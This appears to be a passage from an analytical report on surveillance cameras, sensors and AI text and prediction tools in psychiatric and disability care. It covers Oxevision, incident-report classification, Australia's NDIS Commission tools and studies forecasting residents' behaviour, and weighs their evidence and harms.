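Much of the argument in England concerns Oxevision, a camera-based system that monitors movement in patients' rooms and can measure pulse and breathing from a distance. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, explains in *Vision based monitoring systems* that such systems may also record short clips, clear or blurred, for staff to view.

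The table gives the main results on violence, self-harm and restriction from the studies in the review.

| Technology and setting | Comparison | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based monitoring, one male psychiatric intensive care ward | The year before and the year after | Assaults fell from 244 to 145, and sedating injections linked to assaults from 85 to 48 | No comparison ward; commercial conflict of interest |
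| Camera-based monitoring, two acute wards | Two similar wards without it | Self-harm in bedrooms fell 44% relative to the comparison wards | On the monitored wards alone the fall was 22% and could be chance; commercial conflict of interest |
| Camera-based monitoring in seclusion, one women's intensive care ward | The three months before | No significant change in how often or how long staff secluded patients | Small study; commercial conflict of interest |
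| CCTV, two closed wards in Finland | The year before and the year after | Violent acts fell from 70 to 57 | Hospital also cut the number of beds; no significance test |
| Body-worn cameras, five English wards | Same period before the cameras | Emergency restraint fell on three wards and rose on two | No significance test |
| Body-worn cameras, one acute and one intensive care ward in London | Six months before, during and after | Use of restrictive practices was lowest on both wards after staff stopped wearing the cameras | No comparison ward |

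In the London study of body-worn cameras, restrictive practice on the intensive care ward fell when the cameras were introduced. It fell again after they were removed, and staff had reported using them on fewer than one shift in ten, so something else was probably reducing it. Comparing only the periods before and during the trial would have made the cameras look effective. The study in the table's first row has no period after removal, so nobody can tell whether the same thing happened there.

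The 44% fall in self-harm is relative to the comparison wards. If self-harm fell by only 22% on the monitored wards, much of the 44% must come from self-harm rising on the comparison wards. Cameras may have protected the monitored wards from whatever was happening elsewhere in the hospital, or the comparison wards may have had a bad year. With only two wards in each group, it's hard to tell which.

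The large fall in sedating injections, from 85 to 48, is the most relevant result for restrictive practices. It is plausible, because fewer assaults should mean fewer injections. But the study covered a single ward with no comparison, and employees of a surveillance technology company co-wrote it.

Preventing falls is a more promising use. A cost model in the review, which also had commercial funding, pooled before-and-after data from older people's psychiatric wards, in which night-time bedroom falls were 48% lower with monitoring. Monitoring could reduce falls because a worker who knows that a frail patient is getting up can go and help.

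*Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results that suggest sensors could halve the number of falls. It also reports that few studies have tested sensors thoroughly in clinical use, and that the number of falls in each study tends to be very small. False alarms are common. On one geriatric ward, 32% of a mattress sensor's alarms for patients leaving their beds were false, and in nursing homes more than half of radar sensors' fall alarms were false. A worker might accept a false alarm every other time for a man who has broken his hip twice, but if she is alone on the night shift with four residents, she may start to ignore the alarms.

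The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, has heard about the death of Elise Sebastian, who was 16. According to her family's lawyer, staff muted the alerts from the Oxevision monitoring system and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive. The inquiry also heard that five patients monitored with Oxevision at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which draws on a *Guardian* report. That figure doesn't show that monitoring caused any of the deaths, and staff may be more likely to monitor patients they think are at risk.

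LIO, the company behind Oxevision, told the inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm in 1,774 incidents. That number is about as hard to interpret as the five deaths, because nobody knows how many of those patients staff would have reached anyway. Campaigners oppose the system on both privacy and safety grounds. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) links to a paper that finds no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety. In October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending the system across England.

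### What the NHS now tells hospitals

In February 2025 NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* set out what hospitals should do before they buy or use such systems. They should ask for consent from every patient who has the capacity to give it. If a patient lacks capacity and nobody else can lawfully consent, the hospital should make a formal decision in the patient's best interests. Hospitals should never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure or use it to make up for low staffing. If there is little good evidence for a product, they should run a trial and get an independent evaluation before rolling it out. The principles cover NHS-funded psychiatric wards for people with a learning disability and autistic people, but not ordinary group homes.

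NSUN, a mental health network led by people who have used services, called the principles "vague and disappointing" because they ask trusts to act ethically without obliging them to. Rethink Mental Illness, which published *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), called in 2025 for a pause in the use of Oxevision until trusts could show that they follow the principles in practice. The Royal College of Psychiatrists was more favourable. Its *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (2025) suggests that monitoring may have a positive role, though the College opposes blanket use and wants independent research designed with patients.

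The Care Quality Commission tells hospitals not to use vision-based systems for surveillance. That guidance is hard to reconcile with a camera that can run day and night in someone's bedroom. A LIO manager answered "Possibly, yes" when asked at the inquiry whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy.

### Do sensors replace locks and restraint?

Advocates of trackers hope that staff who can find a resident quickly will rely less on locked units, physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. Grigorovich, Kulandaivelu and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Affecting the Implementation, Use, and Adoption of Real-Time Location System Technology*, reviewed research on tracking people with dementia or other cognitive disabilities in long-term care. They found 12 publications, seven of them Dutch. Half covered only people with dementia, and only three included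 residents' views. They report a "striking lack of evidence" that trackers improve the lives of residents or staff.

*The Use of Surveillance Technology in Residential Facilities for People with Dementia or Intellectual Disabilities* (Niemeijer et al., 2014) draws on observations of and interviews with staff at two Dutch facilities, a nursing home for people with dementia and a facility for people with intellectual disabilities. Staff continued their rounds despite the technology, and sometimes switched devices off because there were so many alarms. Although they could track residents who wandered, they often preferred to keep them close by, and behind locked doors at night. They sometimes forgot to remove a resident's electronic bracelet after the reason for wearing it had passed.

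So staff in these facilities mostly added the technology to what they already did. The study is small and did not count locked doors before and after, so it does not show how often a sensor replaced a lock. Still, it fits with the Queensland inquiry's finding that residents under restrictive practices were more likely than others to be electronically monitored. Niemeijer and colleagues also reported in 2015 that some residents used their new freedom to wander or find a quiet place, some got lost, and others resisted the devices because they felt stigmatised, missed company or disliked being watched. According to Grigorovich and colleagues, residents could also tell when a device gave somebody else more freedom than they had.

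Staff have understandable reasons to keep the lock. If Colin gets out through an unlocked door and a car hits him, the worker on duty will have to explain why she trusted a sensor, but probably nobody will question her if the door stays locked for another year. A locked door also works while she is in the shower room with someone else, whereas a sensor works only if she can stop what she is doing and go to Colin. A home with one worker at night may therefore be unable to replace the lock with a sensor, however good the sensor is.

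There is some evidence that GPS ankle devices replaced some staff escorts for patients on leave from a medium-secure psychiatric unit in London. Patients wore the devices only if they consented, except for some high-risk transfers. The review by Griffiths and colleagues describes a comparison of three months in 2011 with the same months of 2010, before the devices were introduced. Patients took more leave in total, yet staff costs fell slightly, from £163,390 to £161,050, which suggests that patients went out more often without an escort. There were six leave violations in each period, but none in 2011 was an escape from escorted leave, compared with two in 2010.

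The saving of £2,340 was small next to the £34,653 cost of monitoring over the same three months. The study was of low quality, but it measured whether people actually went out more, which the dementia and disability research mostly hasn't. The unit had a rule about who could go out with a device, so the device was tied to a decision to allow more freedom. This differs from buying trackers and leaving staff to decide what to do with them, as homes may be inclined to do.

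Lahr and colleagues argue that sensors support autonomy most when they replace a stronger restriction, such as tying someone down to prevent a fall. This seems right, but a home can claim that benefit only if it used to restrain the person and has stopped.

### Who is watched, and who sees it

Cameras film residents and workers together, but the two groups do not have equal control over the footage. This is clear with body-worn cameras, because staff decide when to record. Some patients in the studies Griffiths and colleagues reviewed thought this made the footage biased, and worried that they could not get access to it. Others felt safer because a recording could support their account against a worker's. Staff worried that managers would use the cameras to check up on them.

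Berridge and Grigorovich (2022), in *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, discuss the same problem in nursing homes in the United States and Canada. Immigrant women and women from racial minorities do most of the direct care there, often for low pay and without job security. The technology monitors them along with the residents, while the staff shortage that makes it attractive remains. Grigorovich and colleagues found that workers are reluctant to adopt trackers when one aim is to monitor staff. Some took tags off residents, let batteries run down or did not respond to alerts. If a home uses one system both to catch bad workers and to help good ones, both groups may resist it.

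People under surveillance often do not know why, or even that it is happening. In three German psychiatric intensive care units, only 44% of patients monitored by video understood the reason at the time, and 56% did a few days after it ended. In the study of five English wards, 68% of the patients surveyed said they had been told that some nurses wore cameras. Understanding is presumably less common among residents with limited speech than among these patients, who could answer a survey, but nobody seems to have measured it.

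Who can see the information also depends on the device. A security company monitored the GPS devices that one group of hospital patients wore on leave. Lahr and colleagues note that relatives who agree to monitoring may get data that the person would have preferred to keep private. Radar and lidar sensors reduce the privacy problem because they do not directly produce an image that identifies someone. They are therefore better than cameras for detecting falls, but of little use for proving who hit a resident.

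### What happens to staffing

Much of the financial case for bedroom cameras depends on reducing staff hours. In the cost model that pooled data from several English trusts, one-to-one observation, in which a worker stays with a single patient, fell from 2.38 to 1.79 hours per occupied bed per day on acute wards and from 2.61 to 1.21 on older people's wards. This reduction was the largest source of savings on both types of ward. In an earlier model of acute wards, the system would cost an average ward £10,633 a year more than it saved if observation hours did not fall.

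NHS England tells hospitals not to use technology adopted specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients, which rules out buying cameras mainly for the savings in these cost models. But one-to-one observation can mean a stranger sitting by the bed all night, and some patients would surely prefer a sensor. NHS England also asks hospitals to check whether the technology frees up staff time and whether staff then spend that time with patients, while the cost models count only the hours saved.

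Lahr and colleagues warn that if staff come only when an alarm sounds, residents may have less company during the day. This did not happen in the Dutch facilities that Niemeijer and colleagues visited, because staff kept doing their rounds. The outcome may depend on whether the manager removes a worker from the roster when the sensors are installed. Losing that company would be serious for Colin, because the worker who chats with him over breakfast is also the person most likely to notice that he is chewing on one side.

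Some people want fewer staff around. Lowry and Dunbar interviewed Michelle, who receives support from an Illinois provider and used to live in a home with staff at all hours. Her living room now has cameras that come on only after the staff leave at night, and she attended the committee meeting that reviewed them. She cooks, does her own laundry and comes and goes as she likes, except that she has to stay in for her medication, which a worker must come to give and record on the computer. The interview appears in a newsletter from an organisation that promotes remote support, so it is unlikely to be typical. Michelle can also say what she thinks of the cameras, and knows when they are on.

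## What happens when software sorts incident reports?

If a worker notices that Colin is chewing on one side, it helps him only if she tells someone or writes it down. Much of what managers and regulators know about a resident comes from incident reports, which are staff's written records of injuries, outbursts, restraints, alleged abuse and similar events. Some managers and regulators have begun to sort these reports with software. Unlike a camera, which records the resident directly, this software works only from what staff chose to write.

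### From a worker's memory to the regulator's queue

Suppose Colin turns his head away when a worker brushes the teeth on the left side of his mouth. She is running late and tries again. He hits her forearm, and she holds his wrists for about half a minute while he cries out. He puts a hand to his cheek, and she gives him his as-needed sedative. His behaviour support plan allows the sedative but not the hold. She writes her report at three in the afternoon, after making lunch for four people.

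A support worker first has to decide whether to report an incident at all. A light blow may not seem worth twenty minutes at the computer. If she restrained the resident without authorisation, describing the hold could get her into trouble, but she can leave it out without writing anything false.

Providers also fail to pass reports on. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Australia declared that Lifestyle Solutions, a disability provider, had failed to notify the NDIS Commission of 148 incidents reportable within 24 hours and 49 reportable within five business days, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The court ordered $2.5 million in penalties that day, including $500,000 for failing to notify the Commission in time, according to the firm's *What is the regulatory landscape for NDIS providers?* Unregistered providers do not have to notify the Commission at all.

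The number of reports can also change when the number of incidents has not. In *Impact of the initial response to COVID‐19 on long‐term care*, Schuengel, Tummers and colleagues (2020) analysed reports from 's Heeren Loo, a Dutch provider with more than 14,000 clients, about 6,300 of them in its care homes. When the Netherlands locked down in March 2020, reports of medication errors fell by about 23%. Staff may have made fewer mistakes because the days had become more regular, but Schuengel and colleagues also suggest that staff under pressure may have reported fewer of them. We cannot tell from the counts which explanation is right.

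If Colin's worker does report the incident, the form affects how she describes it. At 's Heeren Loo, staff recorded when and where an incident happened, who was involved, what type it was, whether anyone was injured and what followed. The types were aggression, fire setting, medication error, unexplained absence, accidents and other unsafe situations. Only medication error mainly describes something staff did. There was no separate type for pain or restraint, so a worker using this form would probably file Colin's incident under aggression. On average, 617 of the provider's 1,051 weekly reports were in that category.

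The software then uses the category to help calculate a severity score. Suppose the home's system adds points for an injury to a worker and for use of medication. Colin's report scores three out of five, and his toothache adds nothing because the form has no box for it.

The NDIS Commission might hear about the incident as restraint, as neglect or not at all, depending on which part of it the provider recognises. Providers must report harm to participants, so Colin's blow to a worker is not reportable, but a blow to a housemate would be. The provider must report the hold as an unauthorised restrictive practice within five business days, or within 24 hours if it harmed Colin. If staff ignore signs of toothache for months, that might count as neglect.

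Providers have some choice even among the official categories. From April to June 2026, Queensland providers sent the Commission 401 notifications of abuse and 114 of unlawful physical contact, while Victorian providers sent 358 and 256. A report of a worker slapping a resident could plausibly go under either category, so some of the difference may come from how providers in each state usually classify incidents.

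New definitions also change the figures, as they did in Victoria. In Tasmania, providers reported unauthorised chemical restraint of 55 people in April to June 2025 and of 160 in the next quarter, when the state's new law took effect. The rise probably reflects the law's definitions rather than a threefold increase in the number of people sedated.

### Two accounts of the same morning

The worker could write a short report:

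"Colin became aggressive during hygiene and assaulted staff. Staff redirected him and gave PRN as per plan. Colin settled."

PRN is the usual abbreviation for as-needed medication. Or she could write a detailed one:

"Colin turned away twice when I brushed the left side of his mouth. I tried again and he hit my arm. I held his wrists until he stopped. He cried out and held his cheek. I gave him his PRN."

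She could defend everything in the short report except perhaps the word "redirected". But it names Colin as the cause and omits all the details that suggest he was in pain.

The simplest software sorts reports using a list of words and the category each one triggers, so that "assaulted" means physical aggression and "held" means possible restraint. These rules would find no restraint in the short report, because "redirected" is not on the list. In the detailed report they would flag "held" twice, once for his wrists and once for his cheek. A manager can see why a report got its label and can add "redirected" to the list, but the software will then also flag reports that use the word for steering someone from the kitchen to the lounge.

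A trained text classifier learns its weights from labelled reports. In a simple version, each word adds to or subtracts from a total *s*, which the software converts into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)). Suppose the starting value for "physical aggression" is −1.5, and the words in the short report add 1.6 for "aggressive", 1.9 for "assaulted", 0.4 for "redirected" and 0.6 for "PRN". The total is 3.0, which gives a probability of 95%. In the detailed report, "hit" adds 1.5 and "PRN" adds 0.6, but "cried" and "cheek" together subtract 1.4 because they appeared mostly in labelled reports about illness. The total is −0.8, which gives a probability of 31%. If the threshold is 50%, the classifier labels only the short report as aggression.

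The classifier reflects the habits of whoever labelled the earlier reports. If staff have always ticked "aggression" after a struggle over toothbrushing, it will apply that label too. It will also appear accurate if the developers test it against those same labels.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can sort reports without local training data. Someone gives it category definitions and a report, and it generates labels and often a summary. It can identify holding someone's wrists as possible restraint even if the report doesn't use that word. From the detailed report, it would probably connect the left side of the mouth, the cry and the hand on the cheek, but the short report doesn't include those details. It might also turn a thin account into a summary that looks complete, such as "resident assaulted staff during personal care and was successfully calmed". Its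 labels can change when someone rewrites the instructions or updates the model, so it may put similar reports in different categories in March and June.

The table shows the labels that each method might plausibly give.

| Method | Short report | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|
| Word rules | Physical aggression; medication given | Physical aggression; possible restraint, flagged twice; medication given |
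| Trained classifier | Physical aggression (95%) | Below the threshold for aggression (31%), so a person has to sort it |
| Large language model | Physical aggression by resident; sedative to check against the plan | Possible pain; refusal of care; possible unauthorised hold; blow to a worker |

A better model helps a lot with detailed reports but hardly at all with short ones. A home that wants to understand why Colin hits people would probably gain more from teaching staff to describe what happened just before each incident than from buying better software.

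### What the Australian regulator's tools do

Until February 2026, the NDIS Commission publicly stated that it did not use AI, according to APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*, which logs changes to public statements on AI. The Commission then announced that it would use large language models on complaints, reportable incidents and audit reports. ANU Cybernetics' *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission* has a copy of the February text. On 2 December 2026, the Commission replaced that text with a rewritten version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement*.

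| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Due to start in late February | In use |
| Technology | Large language models | "AI-enabled text analysis tools" |
| Task | Add summary information to documents to support further analysis | Organise, summarise and analyse information; identify possible signs of risk; direct attention to higher-risk matters |
| Examples | Signs that a participant was injured or is a child; main topics; names of providers and workers | None |
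| Decisions | The models make no regulatory decisions | The tools make no regulatory decisions and determine no outcomes |
| Recommendations | The models recommend no regulatory action | No equivalent commitment |
| Data | Processed in a secure internal environment | Processed in a secure environment; the tools do not share Commission data or learn from it |

The tools may well be the same ones, described less specifically. But in February the software was described as attaching notes to documents, while the December description includes helping staff to "focus attention on higher-risk matters". Software that does this influences what an officer looks at first, and with 9,753 notifications in a quarter, a report it does not mark as high-risk may wait a long time.

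The Commission classifies the tools as analytics, not as AI that informs decisions. But under its December statement, the second category includes AI that "substantially and directly" informs a decision affecting someone's rights or interests, and failure to act counts as a decision. If an officer reads every report and uses the labels only as a guide, "analytics" seems a fair description. If officers never reach the reports at the bottom of the list, the software has in effect helped to decide that nobody will act on them. The Commission commits to keeping staff responsible for all assessments, but does not state whether a person reads every report.

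According to the February text, officers may also use the annotations to search for relevant records. An officer looking for unauthorised holds at Colin's home could find the detailed report and miss the short one, with no sign that anything was missing.

The December version adds some safeguards. The Commission now keeps an internal register of its AI uses, assigns each one to a senior executive, and has a process for escalating unintended effects. It still does not publish how often the tools miss an injury or mislabel a report.

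### Is the risk engine running?

The Commission has also sought outside help to build a "risk engine" that would go beyond labelling, according to iTnews' *NDIS Commission to have a new intelligent risk engine by August*. The engine would give automated scores and risk tiers to "providers, workers, participants and networks that present the greatest risk of harm", poor quality, fraud or non-compliance. The essential parts were due between May and August 2026, with final handover by May 2027. The procurement documents ruled out automated enforcement and described the engine as support for human decisions, including faster sorting of incidents.

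It is unclear whether the risk engine is running. The NDIS Commission's *2026–27 Corporate Plan* (August 2026) describes a pilot of a related system, the Risk-based Regulatory Prioritisation Model, which ranks complaints, reportable incidents and intelligence according to common thresholds. The December statement does not list the risk engine among the approved AI uses, although an engine that adds up indicators by fixed rules might not count as AI. The Commission's *Digital transformation* page announces a new portal for reporting incidents but does not mention an engine. The engine may be late, in testing, or operating under another name.

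A participant's score could also be ambiguous, because someone who "presents" a risk of harm could be likely to harm others or to be harmed by them. Colin might get a high score because workers keep restraining him or because he keeps hitting them. These situations need very different responses, but an officer who saw only the tier would not know which one applied.

A score based on notifications could also make honest providers look worse, as totals of restrictive practices do, unless the engine flags providers that report suspiciously few incidents. The Commission warns that the number of notifications does not correlate with the number of actual instances of harm, because several notifications may concern the same matter and some describe allegations or near misses.

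The Commission acknowledges in its corporate plan that the model can only work if staff can handle the matters it ranks. Better sorting helps staff find urgent reports sooner, but they still have to phone the home.

### What Dutch reports reveal about staff responses

In the Dutch research, Schuengel and colleagues used weekly counts and ordinary statistics, not AI. They found that aggression reports at 's Heeren Loo dropped by about 9% when lockdown began and then rose by roughly 2% a week, while remaining within the range of earlier years. They could not examine how staff responded, because the counts left out what staff had written about follow-up. Their analysis did not label individual residents, which makes it one of the less intrusive uses of incident data.

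One member of that team, Joep Tummers, has also worked on combining daily notes with other care records. In Wageningen University & Research's *Using Artificial Intelligence for people with intellectual disabilities*, he explained that longer daily reports often mean an aggressive episode is imminent. The article gives no accuracy figure. If the pattern is real, it is probably because staff have already noticed that something is wrong and are writing more about it. A manager could respond to longer reports by asking the worker what has changed, without predicting anything.

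Another group studied aggression reports on 1,115 residents with intellectual disabilities at a Dutch care organisation. They used process mining, which reconstructs sequences of events from dated records. *Towards Understanding Aggressive Behavior in Residential Care Facilities Using Process Mining* (2019) distinguishes residents who showed only one type of aggression from those who showed several, and reports that physical aggression towards people played a key role in the patterns. A behavioural expert from the organisation checked the results.

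Verhoef and Lu (2023) looked more closely at staff responses in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Responses in Care Processes*, a later study of 21,384 reports from 2015 to 2017, also on 1,115 clients. The records covered eight responses, including talking to the resident, distraction, seclusion and holding with force. Talking was the most common response to verbal aggression and to physical aggression against people or objects. For self-injury, staff most often took no measure.

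Verhoef and Lu wanted to know whether software could find a better set of responses. They estimated how often each response led to each kind of next incident, as a proportion of the times staff chose that response. They then trained two learning algorithms on a simulation built from these estimates. An algorithm gained a point if nine days passed without another report. It lost four points if the next incident was physical aggression against a person and three if it was self-injury. It also lost two points for choosing seclusion or holding, but none for talking or doing nothing.

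The algorithms did slightly worse than the most common staff responses, with average scores of −1.127 and −1.168 against −1.105. In runs of three or more incidents they did slightly better, at −7.266 and −7.275 against −7.342. In those longer runs, the most common staff response was always to talk to the resident. The algorithms' only change was to do nothing when a resident self-injured.

It would be a mistake to take that as advice, because the simulation included the type of aggression but not pain or what led up to the incident. If Colin bites his hand because of his tooth, staff do nothing, and nobody files another report for nine days, the algorithm counts that as a success, even if staff have just stopped reporting. Verhoef and Lu chose simple scores so that experts could discuss them, and did not test the policies on residents. A related paper, *Reinforcement learning for optimizing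 responses in care processes*, adds a method that accounts for the time between incidents, which may improve on the nine-day cut-off.

How Verhoef and Lu prepared the data may have mattered more. Staff could record several responses to one incident, but the researchers kept only the most frequent one. If a worker talked to a resident and then secluded him, the data would probably include only the talking. The researchers also removed episodes with missing staff responses, which cut the data from 8,800 episodes to 8,013 and from 19,848 incidents to 15,464. The removed episodes contained an average of 5.6 incidents each, compared with 1.9 in those that remained. This is partly inevitable, since longer episodes give staff more chances to leave a response blank. But the study therefore lost many of the residents with the most repeated incidents, and these are the residents for whom it would be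 most useful to know what staff did.

### Finding what nobody has time to read

The best argument for the software is that nobody can read every report. At the rate Schuengel and colleagues found, 's Heeren Loo's staff file about 55,000 a year. Five workers may each record a small bruise on the same resident in five different weeks, and each bruise looks trivial on its own. A program that groups reports by resident and type of injury can show a manager all five together.

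The software could also find restraint that staff described but did not report as restraint. Suppose 1% of 50,000 reports describe an unreported hold. If the software has 80% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports, a manager will have 2,875 reports to read, of which 400 describe an unreported hold. That is a precision of about 14%, but a manager who read 2,875 reports at random would expect to find only about 29 holds. Low precision is much more acceptable here than in an alert to a worker on shift, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to read and does not lead anyone to restrain a resident.

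The same software would miss 100 holds. The reports of those holds are no less likely to be noticed than before if managers still read some unflagged reports, but they may almost never be noticed if everyone assumes that the software would have flagged any hold.

A provider could also look for missing reports by comparing daily notes, medication records and incident reports. If the medication chart shows that a resident had his sedative eleven times in March but there are only four incident reports, somebody should ask about the other seven doses. Comparing records works better than judging a report by its tone, because a worker would have to leave an incident out of every record to hide it. It might also pick up neglect, which rarely produces a dramatic event. A resident with no dental visit for two years and six notes about refusing food would stand out, even if no single note was alarming.

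A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the labels used for comparison. It can match the categories staff ticked 95% of the time and still always label distress from toothache as aggression. To find out whether it detects abuse or unreported restraint, evaluators need evidence that does not come from the worker who wrote the report, such as camera footage, medical records or investigation findings. This evidence is expensive to collect, and developers who have only the reports may be tempted to skip it.

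### When the label outlasts the incident

The software is least reliable where the writer has a reason to mislead. A worker who hits residents may also be the one reporting incidents, and she can write that a resident, Colin, fell during an outburst. A language model might detect that he has fallen on six of her shifts and on nobody else's, which would be very valuable. But it cannot detect the lie from a single well-written report. A manager who sees the label "fall, low severity" may be less suspicious than one who reads the whole account and wonders why Colin was alone with her in the garage.

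Categories also drop context that a later reader may need. Colin's short and detailed reports could both appear on a monthly chart as "physical aggression, severity three", the same label given to a man who attacked a housemate without warning. The chart would then show a rise in aggression in Colin's home. The obvious remedies would be more staff or more sedation, because the chart omits the details suggesting that Colin may need a dentist.

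Finally, labels can stay on file, just as a wristband's scores can. The Commission adds every concern it receives to its systems for use as intelligence. A new home considering Colin may get a summary recording fourteen assaults on staff. Workers there would have some reason to keep their distance, because of a record that he does not know about and did not write. Old labels can also become training data for later predictions, which then repeat their mistakes.

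A human-written file can do the same harm, and staff were calling residents aggressive long before text classifiers existed. But a manager who reads fourteen old reports may notice that every incident happened at the bathroom sink. A total of fourteen does not show that pattern, and it reaches more people because it is easier to share. If a dentist eventually finds an abscess, the reports turn out to be a record of untreated pain, but they will stay filed as assaults unless somebody changes them.

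## How well can software predict a resident's behaviour?

A model trained on Colin's file would learn to predict assaults, because staff recorded his reactions to a toothache as fourteen assaults. Researchers who build forecasting software mostly avoid this problem by having trained observers mark each episode as it happens or from video. These labels are better than incident reports, but they can only be collected where observers can work, such as classrooms, clinics and psychiatric wards, so the research includes very few adults in ordinary group homes. *Beyond the Outburst*, an article on irritability in autistic adults, describes research with wearable sensors as "almost exclusively pediatric".

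Forecasts also cover different periods. A wearable sensor may give a few minutes' warning, enough for a worker to turn off the radio or put the toothbrush down. Daily care records may suggest that tomorrow will be difficult, so a manager could postpone a haircut. A questionnaire may identify a child who is likely to injure himself over the coming year and should get help early, but it cannot predict what he will do this afternoon. Good results for one kind of forecast do not show that the others work.

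### From a wristband to a forecast

In *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2023) tested a typical method on 70 autistic inpatients aged 5 to 19 at four American hospitals. Each participant wore a wristband with three sensors, which measured movement, the pulse of blood under the skin, and how well the skin conducts electricity. The pulse gives the time between heartbeats, and skin conductivity rises when a person sweats under stress.

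While the participants went about their day, research staff used a phone app to mark the start and end of every episode of self-injury, aggression towards others, tantrum or meltdown. The app ran on the same clock as the wristband, so the researchers could match each episode to the signals that came before it.

Every 15 seconds, the software then summarises the previous one to three minutes of signals, for example by calculating each signal's average and how much it varied. For training, it pairs these summaries with whether an episode happened in the next one to three minutes. Logistic regression, the simplest method the researchers tried, weights the summaries and combines them into a probability, as the text classifier did with the words in Colin's incident report. During training, a penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not rely too heavily on a coincidence. In use, the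 software would recalculate the probability every 15 seconds and send an alert whenever it passed the threshold.

This calculation does not include the reason the signals changed. If Colin's pulse often rose before he hit someone while the observers were watching, his score will also go up when climbing the stairs raises his pulse.

Some people cannot wear the device. Of the 86 young people who enrolled, eight could not tolerate the wristband, often because they were sensitive to touch. *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* describes a gradual process for getting 77 autistic inpatients used to the same kind of sensor, which suggests how much preparation a home might need before collecting data.

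### Ten minutes ahead, in a classroom

*Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* (Kartha, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to residential disability care. Its participants were nine male residents, aged 10 to 21, of The Center for Discovery, a New York provider of residential programmes for people with autism and multiple disabilities. They were recorded in their classrooms, not where they live.

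The residents wore sensor bands, eight of them on the ankle, that measured movement, skin conductance and skin temperature. Behaviour analysts and research assistants marked episodes on video, which gave 110.7 hours of labelled data. That is too little to train a large model from scratch, so the researchers started with components already trained on other people's data. The movement component, for example, was trained on more than 3,000 hours of wearable recordings. The researchers cut the classroom data into five-second pieces and labelled each piece with what was happening ten minutes later. They tested the model on residents whose data it had not been trained on, which is a fairly demanding test.

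The model predicted ten minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.78, a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.31. It missed nearly half of the positive pieces, and about two-thirds of its warnings were wrong. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few residents, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.68 to 0.88.

The averages also hide large differences between residents. For one young man with frequent episodes, the AUROC was 0.90, recall was 77% and about half the warnings were right. For another, recall was 7%. For a third, precision was 6.5%, so 14 out of 15 warnings were false. A provider could not have known in advance which result it would get, though Kartha and colleagues suggest the model works better for people with more episodes.

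The behaviour the model predicted was often not dangerous. The labels covered more than 1,200 events of stereotypy (repetitive movement such as jumping), about 700 of self-injury and only about 100 of aggression. When the model had to distinguish these types ten minutes ahead, it identified 2% of the aggression and 1% of the self-injury, and classed nearly all the rest as no behaviour. Combining aggression and self-injury into one high-risk category raised recall to 24%, but the AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The figure of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that a home would get ten minutes' warning of aggression.

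One of the researchers' examples of aggression is labelled "hands on ears". The young person may have done something else at the same moment, but someone who covers his ears may also find the room too loud. If a model is trained to classify this as aggression, it will repeat the mistake for as long as a school uses it.

The score also barely depends on how far ahead the model predicts. It was 0.79 for detecting behaviour as it happened, 0.78 ten minutes before and above 0.75 half an hour before. Kartha and colleagues take this as a sign that early warning is feasible. It may be, but a model that detected a gradual build-up of distress ought to do noticeably better just before an episode than half an hour earlier. Movement accounted for about 90% of the model's decisions, skin conductance for 8% and temperature for 2%. A student who is rocking now will often still be rocking in ten minutes,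 so a model that relies mostly on movement could score well without detecting any early sign of an episode.

Finally, the researchers tested the model on data from another group, and it failed. That group had worn a different device, on the wrist, and its sensors took readings at different rates. More training could fix some of this, but a home that switched to another brand of wristband might have to film its residents and label their behaviour again.

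### Thirty seconds ahead, in a clinic

A team at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee tried to detect distress before it turned into behaviour of concern. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) covers 30 clinic sessions with 15 autistic children aged 3 to 17. The children wore a shirt with five motion sensors and a small microphone, and seven also wore a band that measured pulse and skin conductance.

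The clinicians brought on the distress deliberately. They asked caregivers what upset each child and how the child showed it. A clinician then took away favourite things or made unwelcome demands, and stopped and gave everything back at the first sign of agitation. The clinicians repeated this cycle many times, and trained staff later marked 2,263 such signs on video, or about 75 a session. No child came to harm, and stopping at the first sign is surely better than waiting for a child to start hitting himself. But children at home are not repeatedly upset and calmed in this way, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary evening.

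When staff could first see a sign, the model's AUROC was 0.724. It was 0.632 fifteen seconds earlier and 0.608 thirty seconds earlier, which is only a little better than chance. The early scores are hard to interpret. The model may have detected distress that had already begun but was not yet visible, or the recording may have sounded much the same thirty seconds earlier. The Vanderbilt team says it cannot fully separate these explanations.

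Removing the microphone lowered the score by 0.126, while removing any other sensor changed it by less than 0.02. For the seven children who wore the band, a version that used only the band scored 0.560, against 0.699 for the full set of sensors. The band was nearly useless on its own, although vendors would much rather sell a discreet watch than a microphone that records everybody in the lounge. The microphone may have worked well partly because of the clinic setting, where a child's lapel microphone could pick up the clinician making the unwelcome demand just before the agitation.

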